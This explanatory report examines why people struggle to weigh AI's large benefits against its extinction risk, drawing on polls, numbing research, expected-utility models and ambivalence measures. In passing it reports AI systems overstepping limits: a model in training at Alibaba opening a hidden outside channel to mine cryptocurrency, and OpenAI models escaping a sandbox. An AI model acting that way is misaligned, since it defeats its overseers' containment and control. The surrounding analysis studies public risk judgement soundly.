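# Psychological numbing and the difficulty of weighing AI's large benefits and large risks together

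## Judging a technology that could bring very large gains and very large losses

Psychic numbing, or psychological numbing, is a reduced emotional response to suffering or danger on a large scale. The term began in psychiatry and later spread to research on risk perception, which studies how people judge dangers. Writers on artificial intelligence use this research to explain why people find it hard to weigh AI's possible gains against its possible losses. The gains include cures for diseases and much faster science. The losses extend to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future.

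Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet among respondents who had used an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, 85% had found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Every respondent answered the question about destruction, but only the 58% who had ever used a chatbot rated one, so satisfied users make up about half of all adults. Users most commonly asked chatbots factual questions, and a person can find that useful today and still expect a much more powerful system to end in disaster. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) emphasizes people who read a warning about extinction and then open a chatbot within the hour, but their chatbot use is weak evidence of what they believe, because one person quitting would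 not reduce the danger.

The pollsters also asked whether AI would help to solve problems "like curing cancer and stopping climate change", a benefit closer in scale to the danger. They found that 60% thought this somewhat or very likely. The same people rated the chance of destruction on the same four-point scale, and 53% called it likely. Because these figures add up to 113%, at least 13% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. The overlap could be as high as 53%, if everyone who expected destruction also expected the cures. The published totals therefore don't show whether most people expected both outcomes or the two groups were largely separate.

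The question's wording makes the 53% figure less reliable than it looks. Respondents judged whether AI would destroy humanity "at some point in the future", with no date given, and they couldn't answer "not sure", which 13% chose when the pollsters asked about AI's effect on humanity as a whole. On that second question, 47% expected a mostly negative effect, 29% an equally positive and negative one, and 10% a mostly positive one. Because 53 is more than 47, at least about 6% of the sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't call its effect on humanity mostly negative. Careless answering could produce a group of that size, as could a failure to take in what "destroy humanity" covers.

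### The record so far and the alarm of September 2026

By December 2026 there was evidence of both AI's benefits and its risks. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose system AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Working out a shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic let firms such as Microsoft use a new model that found software flaws programmers had missed for decades, as Sam Harris recounts in a podcast transcript from Singju Post (2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the public because attackers could also use it to find flaws.

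On the other side, the technology critic Tristan Harris describes in that transcript a recent incident at the Chinese company Alibaba. Security staff traced strange network traffic to a model still in training, which had opened a hidden channel to the outside world and begun to mine cryptocurrency. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that in July 2026, after two OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

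None of these events is close in scale to a cure for cancer or human extinction. Anyone who judges AI by outcomes that large is judging forecasts, and in September 2026 one forecast reached a very large audience. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), this began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on the social platform X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model), and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

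Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) notes that he also thought current risks were low; his figure concerned future systems. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and informed people dispute such figures.

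By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). For comparison, Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's very similar complaint on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in two days. Politicians of both main US parties responded to Coxon at once, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". At the end of September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though their expectations of AI in daily life had hardly changed since March.

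Coxon said little that Leike, Sharma and others had not already said, so new information cannot explain the difference in reach. Lichtenberg offers two explanations. Public opinion had already turned against data centres in February and March 2026, which made people more receptive to a warning about AI. There may also have been what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so the view count does not indicate whether Hubinger's estimate is sound.

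### Attention and feeling

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Coxon's post raised the salience of extinction within days, but it may not have changed how much weight anyone gave extinction when judging AI. To explain that weight, psychologists look to affect, the quick feeling that something is good or bad, which can guide a judgement before any reasoning.

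Commentators have used comparisons to make AI's risk easier to feel. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses a scenario in which Boeing's head of safety tells the reader before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys the risk well but leaves out the gain, since the passenger gets only a flight. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, includes a gain by imagining a new kind of nuclear power that would supply the world with cheap energy but carry a 10% chance of killing all human life at some point in the next fifty years. He thinks most people would hold off. They react less strongly to AI because "nuclear" brings to mind bombs and meltdowns, whereas AI brings to mind a helpful program.

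Wiggins writes about investment and offers no data, and the thought experiment has a flaw. Readers have to accept the 10% nuclear risk because it is part of the story, but they are free to doubt Hubinger's 10% for AI. Someone who fears the imaginary reactor more than the real AI may simply disbelieve the AI figure, which Wiggins allows is true of some people. He also expects "bland probabilities" to have little effect on the public. The reaction in September fits poorly with that expectation. Axios reported that the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it, and he gave only a bare probability, along with his position at the company.

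### Two meanings of numbing

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima in 1962 and published the study as *Death in Life* in 1968. Survivors told him that they had seen the dead and dying around them and understood what they saw, but had soon stopped feeling anything. Lifton saw this as a defence, since a person who kept responding to every death would have broken down. In many survivors the numbness lasted long after the danger had passed. He called this psychic numbing, and later extended the term to people who had never been near a bomb, including citizens who lived under the threat of nuclear war and gave it little thought.

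Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon and a founder of research on risk perception, used Lifton's term for something else. In a 2007 paper on genocide, he asked why people who would go to great trouble to rescue one person do so little when they read that hundreds of thousands are dying. He argued that their feeling fails to grow with the number of victims, not that horror has forced them to shut it off, since they are safe and far away. In 1997, he and his colleagues had given the name psychophysical numbing to a narrower experimental finding, that each additional life saved or lost counts for less as the total grows.

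The two meanings of numbing lead to different expectations about AI. If numbing is a defence, people should go numb after the danger has frightened them, and a more frightening message could numb them further. If feeling doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the danger, most people never had much fear to shut off, and a message that made the size easier to grasp should help. Someone who scrolled past Coxon's post was like Slovic's newspaper reader. A safety researcher who thinks about extinction every working day might be closer to what Lifton described.

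The philosopher Günther Anders, a third source from the nuclear age, wrote after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine. He called this difference the "Promethean gap". Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, applies the idea to Coxon's warning. People can picture nuclear war as mushroom clouds, but they have no image for losing control of a superintelligence, so they can discuss the end of humanity "while barely imagining anything at all".

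Mudd thinks the benefits have the opposite problem, because the people rushing AI forward imagine them in great detail: diseases cured, work abolished, humanity spread across the planets. That may be true of Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, two of her examples, but it is doubtful for everyone else. If large numbers numb people to losses, there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't also numb people to gains, since a million cured patients are as much a statistic as a million deaths. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, only 15% thought it very likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer, while 20% thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

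### The claim that people cannot hold both sides in mind

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with the social effects of technology, in an interview on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* (episode 469, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, 2026). Tristan Harris called AI "the ultimate devil's bargain", in which people face a "positive infinity" of benefit and a "negative infinity" of risk at once. He asked listeners to think of a neighbour whose small business now has a team of AI agents, and then of the Alibaba model mining cryptocurrency. "You literally don't hold them in your mind at the same time," he said. In an image he borrowed from his co-founder, Aza Raskin, you see the benefits with one eye closed and the risks with the other closed, but nobody manages to open both and see in depth.

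Harris bases this claim on introspection, and taken literally it is too strong. At least 13% of the Yahoo/YouGov sample called both the cures and the destruction likely, a few lines apart in the same questionnaire. He could fairly reply that agreeing with two statements in turn is very different from weighing them together. His own experience also complicates the idea that people only need to see the two sides together. He appears in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary that presents both the worried and the optimistic case, and he conceded that viewers still tended to lean whichever way they had leaned before. Sam Harris added a different obstacle. He said that the frightening examples are "fun to think about" and that audiences laugh at them, whereas nobody laughs on learning that radioactive waste has contaminated their land.

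The claim combines four hypotheses, and any of them could be true without the rest.

People may take in both the possible gains and the possible losses, but stop responding more strongly as either gets larger. A disaster that kills a million people would then feel much like one that kills everybody, and a cure for one cancer much like a cure for all of them. Extreme gains and extreme losses would both feel only fairly large. Psychophysical numbing is this effect applied to lives. Scope insensitivity is the broader term for valuing an outcome nearly the same when its size changes by a factor of ten or a hundred.

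Alternatively, people may judge both AI's benefits and its risks by their overall feeling about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who likes AI would rate its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it would do the reverse. Across a population, this produces the inverse risk-benefit relation, the tendency to rate what seems beneficial as less risky and vice versa. Raskin's image of the closed eye fits this hypothesis best.

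The example of the neighbour suggests instead that attention is limited, so a person busy with useful agents doesn't think about rogue ones. The nearest established idea is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that worry is limited, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. But that hypothesis is about one danger displacing another. Harris's explanation requires hope to displace fear, and this extension needs its own evidence.

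The last possibility is that people see both the benefits and the risks but dislike feeling torn between them. Ambivalence means holding strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing. Researchers call it "potential" when they compute it from separate ratings of the good and the bad, and "felt" when people report being torn. If the feeling is unpleasant enough, a person may get rid of it by ignoring either the benefits or the risks.

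These hypotheses are in tension. If a single feeling sets both estimates, few people should rate AI high on both benefit and risk, but people must rate it high on both before they can retreat from ambivalence. The size of this group is therefore important, and based on the Yahoo/YouGov totals it could be anywhere from 13% to 53%. The remedies also differ. Clearer numbers might help a reader whose response has flattened, but they would do little for one who understood the numbers and stopped thinking about either the benefits or the risks because considering both was uncomfortable.

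## What a judgement that counts both sides involves

Anyone who says that people give too little weight to AI's benefits, or to its risks, needs some idea of the right weight. The usual standard is expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To calculate the expected utility of a choice, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The best choice is the one with the highest total.

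In its simplest form, the decision about AI has two options. Without advanced AI, life goes on at a utility of U₀. With it, humanity dies out with probability p and otherwise reaches a higher utility, U₁. If extinction has a utility of zero, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × U₁, which is better than doing without AI as long as p stays below a limit:

p* = 1 − U₀ ÷ U₁

A success that doubled the utility of life would justify a risk of up to 50%, and one that raised it by a tenth would justify a risk of up to 9%. The hard part is deciding how much better a successful outcome would be.

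### Ten times the consumption

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from the value Americans put on their own safety. A typical estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's life is about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually.

He also needs to know how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount and utility can rise without limit. At 2 or more, utility stays below a fixed ceiling however much people consume.

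This illustrative example uses Jones's formulas and his figure of six, but the size of the gain is an assumption. Suppose AI immediately and permanently multiplied everyone's consumption by ten and changed nothing else. Let today's consumption be 1, and scale utility so that life today scores 6.

- With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c. Tenfold consumption scores 6 + 2.30 = 8.30, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ 8.30, or 28%.
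- With risk aversion of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Tenfold consumption scores 6.9, and the limit is 1 − 6 ÷ 6.9, or 13%.
- With risk aversion of 3, u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²). Tenfold consumption scores 6.495, and the limit is 1 − 6 ÷ 6.495, or 8%.

Making the gain larger changes little unless utility is logarithmic. With risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption would raise the limit on acceptable risk only from 13% to 14%. Someone who is no more excited by a thousandfold increase in wealth than by a tenfold one may therefore be reasoning correctly. This reasoning doesn't extend to lives, because the utility curve describes what money does for one person. In Jones's calculations, a million deaths count exactly a thousand times as much as a thousand deaths, however similar the two may feel.

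### How long to run a dangerous machine

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive immediately and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. One more year of AI adds a fraction g of a year's consumption but brings an expected loss of δ × v, where δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should stop when the gain equals the loss, which is when v = g ÷ δ.

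If δ is 1%, g ÷ δ is 10. Society should then use the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from six. With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. With risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises 57%, and the total chance of extinction is 4%. If δ is 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is less than six, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up" and chose them to show how much the result depends on them.

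Like the worked example, his second model has a one-off risk, but in this model consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI. The table gives the largest acceptable risk in each case.

| Risk aversion | Worked example: tenfold consumption | Jones: 10% growth a year | Jones: infinite consumption at once | Jones: 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones uses 1.01) | 28% | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
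| 2 | 13% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At risk aversion of 2 or 3, Jones's limits for consumption gains are well below those in the worked example, because people who turn AI down still get much richer, but more slowly. The limits in the final column are far higher because in that case AI also lengthens lives.

### Longer lives and later generations

The ceiling on the benefit from consumption does not apply to extra years of life. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life and changed nothing else, each year would be as good as before, so U₁ would be twice U₀ and the limit would be 50%. Jones also doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200, but his limits at risk aversion of 2 and 3 are below 50% because he gives later years less weight.

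In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning much further. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to dangerous surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and doing without superintelligence would not save them.

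Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, which is the 50% case. One explanation is that people value distant years less than near ones. Bostrom allows for this with a mild adjustment from health economics that makes each added year count for less than the one before. In this example, the adjustment would lower the highest acceptable risk of death from 50% to about 40%.

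*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is mostly about when to launch. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about one person in forty dies in that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is about eight months. If the starting risk is 50%, the first year lowers it by five points, the loss from deaths is little more than one point, and the best delay is over nine years. If safety research doesn't reduce the risk, waiting has no benefit, and in one of the paper's tables it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk.

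All these figures leave out people not yet born. In the example of doubled life, let F be the amount of life that later generations would have, as a multiple of what the living have left. Suppose AI could prevent those later lives but would not otherwise change them. The limit on acceptable risk becomes 1 ÷ (2 + F), which is 50% if F is zero, about 8% if F is 10, and about 1% if F is 100. Jones reaches a similar result by reducing the discount on the future. As the discount approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, even when the benefit is infinite consumption.

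He also found an exception. If AI lengthens the lives of all later generations too, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk, to more than 90% in one calculation. But this assumes that later generations can live longer only if people take the gamble now. If they could get the same medicine a few decades later at a lower risk, hurrying would benefit only those who would die in the meantime, and 1 ÷ (2 + F) would be the better guide.

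Bostrom acknowledges that he has set later generations aside. Haggstrom replies in *Full speed ahead!* that this misrepresents even the living, many of whom care what happens after they die. He adds that taking such a risk would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which no calculation of life expectancy can provide. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that he was isolating one part of a complicated moral question and did not endorse the restricted view all things considered. Commenters there also pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI could score below zero. Any chance of that lowers the limit on acceptable risk.

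Two people can therefore use this standard and disagree about AI without either being biased. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, and Jones finds that people with low consumption should accept more risk than rich people. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers should accept even more risk. To show that someone is biased, a critic needs more specific evidence, such as the person accepting the same risk after learning that the benefit is much smaller.

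### Dividing effort among several dangers

AI also competes for money and attention with pandemics, biological weapons and other dangers that could end humanity. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example of two catastrophes, one with a 4% chance of survival and the other with a 40% chance. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts the overall chance from 1.6% to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% lifts it to only 3.2%, although the improvement looks eight times as large.

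They proved that the best way to divide a budget depends on a ratio calculated for each danger. The ratio is the present chance of surviving the danger divided by how much a given sum would improve that chance. Spending should start with the danger that has the lowest ratio. As the chance of surviving it improves, its ratio rises, and once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, the money should go to both dangers.

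The researchers then asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers. In the first experiment, each of the 783 participants who passed an attention check worked through six problems from a set of 120. On average they spread the money too evenly. They usually gave more to dangers that money could reduce cheaply, which was right, but they didn't respond enough to how likely humanity was to survive each danger without help.

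A second experiment, with 1,289 new participants, tried two remedies. The researchers described every danger by the chance of avoiding it, and told one group how many times the full budget would multiply that chance. Neither change improved the answers. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete spending plans instead, each with its effect on the total risk, but they have not tested this.

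The dangers in these experiments were little more than percentages, so participants' errors probably came more from the arithmetic than from numbing. The errors may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers assumed that every extra dollar reduced a risk by the same amount. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, which would make an even split less wasteful. No participant had to weigh a benefit against a danger, so the results apply to how people would spend a safety budget but provide little evidence about whether they would accept AI.

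### Doubts about the probabilities

Every calculation so far needs a probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these estimates. They say that researchers disagree on the probability, and that putting a figure on speculation makes it look like measurement. Governments also have to choose which dangers to act on, and they give little attention to speculative ones such as alien invasion. Jones's results give this objection some force. In his first model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none, and nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to tell those two values apart.

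But a government that throws out the estimates still has to decide whether to allow the technology, and allowing it is reasonable only if the risk is low enough. Doubt about a 10% estimate does not show that the true figure is 0.1%. The government can still use the calculation to find the highest acceptable risk, then ask whether the evidence puts the actual risk clearly above or below that limit. In the worked example with risk aversion of 2, the limit is 13%, so it does not matter whether the risk is 40% or 90%, but it does matter whether it is 1% or 20%. Where the evidence cannot settle a dispute that affects the decision, the sensible policies are those that do well at both ends of the range.

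The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to the extinction story. Writing in October 2026, after Coxon's resignation, he argued that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions no one else can understand, and that journalists then assumed the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. He is right that knowing how to build a model does not make someone good at forecasting a catastrophe. However, where a claim comes from does not settle whether it is true, and some of the people Ball names do not fit his account well. Bostrom made the case as a philosopher in 2014, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers.

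Someone who accepts Ball's argument can still use expected utility, with a very small p. But if they dismiss the industry's warnings, they should be just as suspicious of the promises about cures and abundance, since AI companies are also a main source of those.

### Irreversible loss and the choice of pace

Another objection is that nothing can compensate for an irreversible loss. Tristan Harris made a version of this objection in remarks published by AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency. He compared AI's benefits to a skyscraper, whose height doesn't help if AI also weakens the foundations. Expected utility calculations already account for part of this, because they multiply each benefit by the chance that someone survives to enjoy it.

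Taken more strictly, the objection means that no benefit can justify any added risk of extinction. Few people could follow that rule, since almost any powerful technology adds some tiny risk. The rule also doesn't clearly count against AI. Humanity could die out without AI, and if AI could prevent a pandemic or a war that would otherwise kill everyone, the rule might favour building it.

The better argument from irreversibility is about timing. A society that waits can still launch later, but extinction is permanent. Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 20%, and that one more year of research would show which. The average risk is 10%, which is within the 13% limit for risk aversion of 2 and tenfold consumption. Launching now scores 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21, against 6 for never launching, so it wins if those are the only two options compared.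 But waiting a year and launching only if the risk turns out to be zero is better, with an average score of 6.45 minus the small loss from a year's delay.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a general model of this problem. People learn about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and they cannot reverse an expansion. The company in charge may want to expand the technology faster than is good for society, because it takes a large share of the gains or does not bear all the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit that regulators adjust as evidence comes in gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company privately learns. The proof does not establish how strict the limit on AI should be.

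Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quantifies one such choice. He uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control. In his alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original development path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so an eighth of it can do the work that previously needed half, and the rest can stay on safety. The risk falls to 8%. Customers get nothing for two years and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

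The 75% is the forecasters' judgement, and the 8% depends on how much protection safety research can provide, which nobody has measured. If it provides much less than Gan assumes, no plan can keep the risk under his ceiling and also meet the deadline. Even so, the comparison is more useful than a yes-or-no question. A person with risk aversion of 2 who was asked only about full speed would refuse, and might never learn that a year's delay could bring the risk below their limit. Jones similarly says it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before applying his own limits.

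Delay does irreversible harm too, because people die while waiting for a cure. Bostrom also warns that a pause could move the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban. He prefers to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before using it widely, when researchers can test the actual system.

### Unequal weights

A judgement can count both sides and still give one more weight. Take someone with risk aversion of 2 who sees a 10% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of tenfold consumption and a 30% chance of no change. Extinction would be a loss of 6 and success a gain of 0.9, so the expected loss is 0.6 and the expected gain is 0.54. This person should turn AI down, although the good outcome is six times as likely as the bad one. If success also doubled everyone's remaining life, it would be a gain of 7.8, the expected gain would rise to 4.68, and the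 same person should accept. Suppose they then also counted later generations with ten times as much life ahead of them as the living, and expected those generations to get the benefits eventually in any case. The expected loss would rise to 6.6 while the expected gain stayed at 4.68, so they should refuse again.

Expecting equally positive and negative effects, as some Yahoo/YouGov respondents did, is not evidence of more careful weighing than expecting mostly negative ones, though it may sound more balanced. Similarly, a message that gives benefits and risks the same space can create a false balance.

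## Measuring whether people see both sides

The poll that opened this report shows only that between 13% and 53% of Americans expect both cures and destruction. To narrow that range, researchers have to record each person's view of the benefits separately from their view of the risks. Many surveys about AI instead ask for a single overall verdict, which shows whether the public leans for or against AI, but not whether people in the middle see large benefits and large risks or little of either.

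### Problems with a single scale

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They asked whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", with answers from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). The midpoint, 4, was "neither an opportunity nor a risk". Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases but also fears that it will kill everyone has no accurate answer to choose. They may choose 4 because it lies halfway, which groups them with people who think AI hardly matters.

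When Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether perceived risk affects the kind of regulation people want, they compared respondents who answered 1 to 3 with those who answered 5 to 7 and left out everyone who answered 4. This gives a clear contrast but excludes any ambivalent people who chose the midpoint. In another analysis, they kept the midpoint group, which supported regulation less than both people who saw a risk and people who saw an opportunity. Someone who sees great benefit and great danger would probably want at least as much regulation as someone who sees mostly benefit, so the midpoint group probably contained many indifferent people. Careless respondents who click the middle of every scale would produce the same pattern, and 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention check.

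The labels are also a problem for a technology with extreme outcomes, because "more often", "usually" and "always" describe how frequently AI is a risk but not how large the risk is. The person at the end of the last section, who expected success to be six times as likely as extinction, could truthfully answer "usually an opportunity" and still be right to reject AI. Answers leaned towards opportunity in most of the seven countries. Yet when respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals, they picked those meant to protect people's safety about 12 percentage points more often than those meant to promote innovation.

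Later in the questionnaire, people who expected AI to affect them personally rated that effect on a scale with a better midpoint, "just as much positive as negative". The scale therefore excludes people who expect no effect. But someone who expects a small benefit and a small harm still gets the same score as someone who expects enormous ones.

Research!America, a medical research advocacy group, has surveyed people about AI by asking them to choose between two statements. Someone who agrees with both can pick only one. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses a similar question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. Respondents in 24 countries judged whether AI is good or bad for humanity, with no option to answer "both", and 57% of the 33,803 who gave a verdict called it good. About 5% of the full sample said they didn't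 know. Some of them may have been torn, but the data don't distinguish them from people who had no view.

Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share who called AI good ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, so people with similar values still disagreed about it. A question that asks only whether AI is good or bad can't show whether many of them saw both sides and slightly favored one, or whether each group contained firm supporters and firm opponents.

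A middle answer helps only if its meaning is clear. When the polling company Verasight asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. Strictly speaking, a person who thinks the benefits and risks are equal should disagree, but they may well choose "neither", so ambivalent respondents are probably spread across both answers.

The Pew Research Center's survey lets people answer that they are "equally concerned and excited" about AI, which accurately describes someone who is torn. In June 2025, 38% of US adults chose this answer, while 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. But the 38% includes some people who have no strong feelings either way, and it leaves out people who are very excited but slightly more concerned.

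### Separate ratings and the ambivalence index

In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two. Respondents first rate how good something is while ignoring its bad qualities, and then rate how bad it is while ignoring its good ones. In 1995 Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin recommended a way to combine the two ratings, which researchers now usually call the Griffin index. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, potential ambivalence is:

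(P + N) ÷ 2 − |P − N|

The first part is the average strength of the two ratings. The second part subtracts the gap between them, because someone with one dominant view is not very ambivalent. The table applies the formula to ratings from 0 to 6 and compares the results with those from subtracting risk from benefit, which is roughly what people have to do in their heads to answer on a single scale.

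| Benefit | Risk | Benefit minus risk | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

Subtraction gives the first three people the same score, although one sees a lot of both benefit and risk and another sees neither. The Griffin index gives them different scores.

The index can also give the same score to people with very different ratings. It equals three times the smaller rating minus the larger rating, all divided by two. Raising the smaller rating by a point therefore adds 1.5 to the score, while raising the larger one subtracts 0.5. Someone who rates the benefits 6 and the risks 2 scores zero, the same as someone who rates both at zero. Publishing only the average index hides this difference, so it is better to also publish how many people gave each pair of ratings.

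The index also doesn't account for the reasons behind the ratings. One person may rate AI's benefits at 6 because it saves them an hour a day, and another because it might end most disease. If both also rate the risks at 6, they get the highest possible score, whether they are thinking of lost jobs or extinction.

Measuring felt ambivalence requires separate questions. Joseph Priester and Richard Petty studied how it relates to calculated ambivalence by asking people how conflicted and how indecisive they felt about a subject, and whether their reactions were one-sided or mixed. The two kinds of ambivalence are usually only moderately correlated. A person can rate AI high on both benefit and risk and feel no conflict, perhaps because they have already decided that the risk is too great. Another may feel torn mainly because their friends disagree.

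The distinction matters for the idea that people ignore one side because considering both is unpleasant, since only felt ambivalence is unpleasant in that way. None of the AI studies in this section reports a measure of felt ambivalence.

### What separate ratings show about AI

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 US adults how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society. Each question had five answers, from "not at all" to "very". 85.6% called AI at least somewhat risky and 75.0% called it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60.6% must have said both.

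That is far above the 13% minimum from the opening poll, but it includes people who answered only "somewhat". If only the top two answers count, 48.6% saw a high risk and 25.5% a high benefit, so the share who saw a high level of both could be anything from zero to 25.5%. The true figure depends on whether people who see more benefit tend to see less risk, a question covered in the section on the affect heuristic.

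People who call AI "somewhat beneficial" aren't necessarily ambivalent, because a moderate rating of the benefits doesn't show what they think of the risks. Someone who finds AI somewhat beneficial and not at all risky is mildly positive. The report accompanying the survey is therefore mistaken to treat the many "somewhat beneficial" answers as a sign of ambivalence.

Two other survey items come closer to the large outcomes in the AI debate. Of the respondents, 65.9% agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, so at least 25.3% agreed with both. However, some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which makes them look ambivalent.

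Eom and colleagues also asked whether creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits". About 26% agreed and 49.5% disagreed. If those who agreed meant it literally, they may see the benefits clearly and still give them no weight, so better information about cures would not change their answer.

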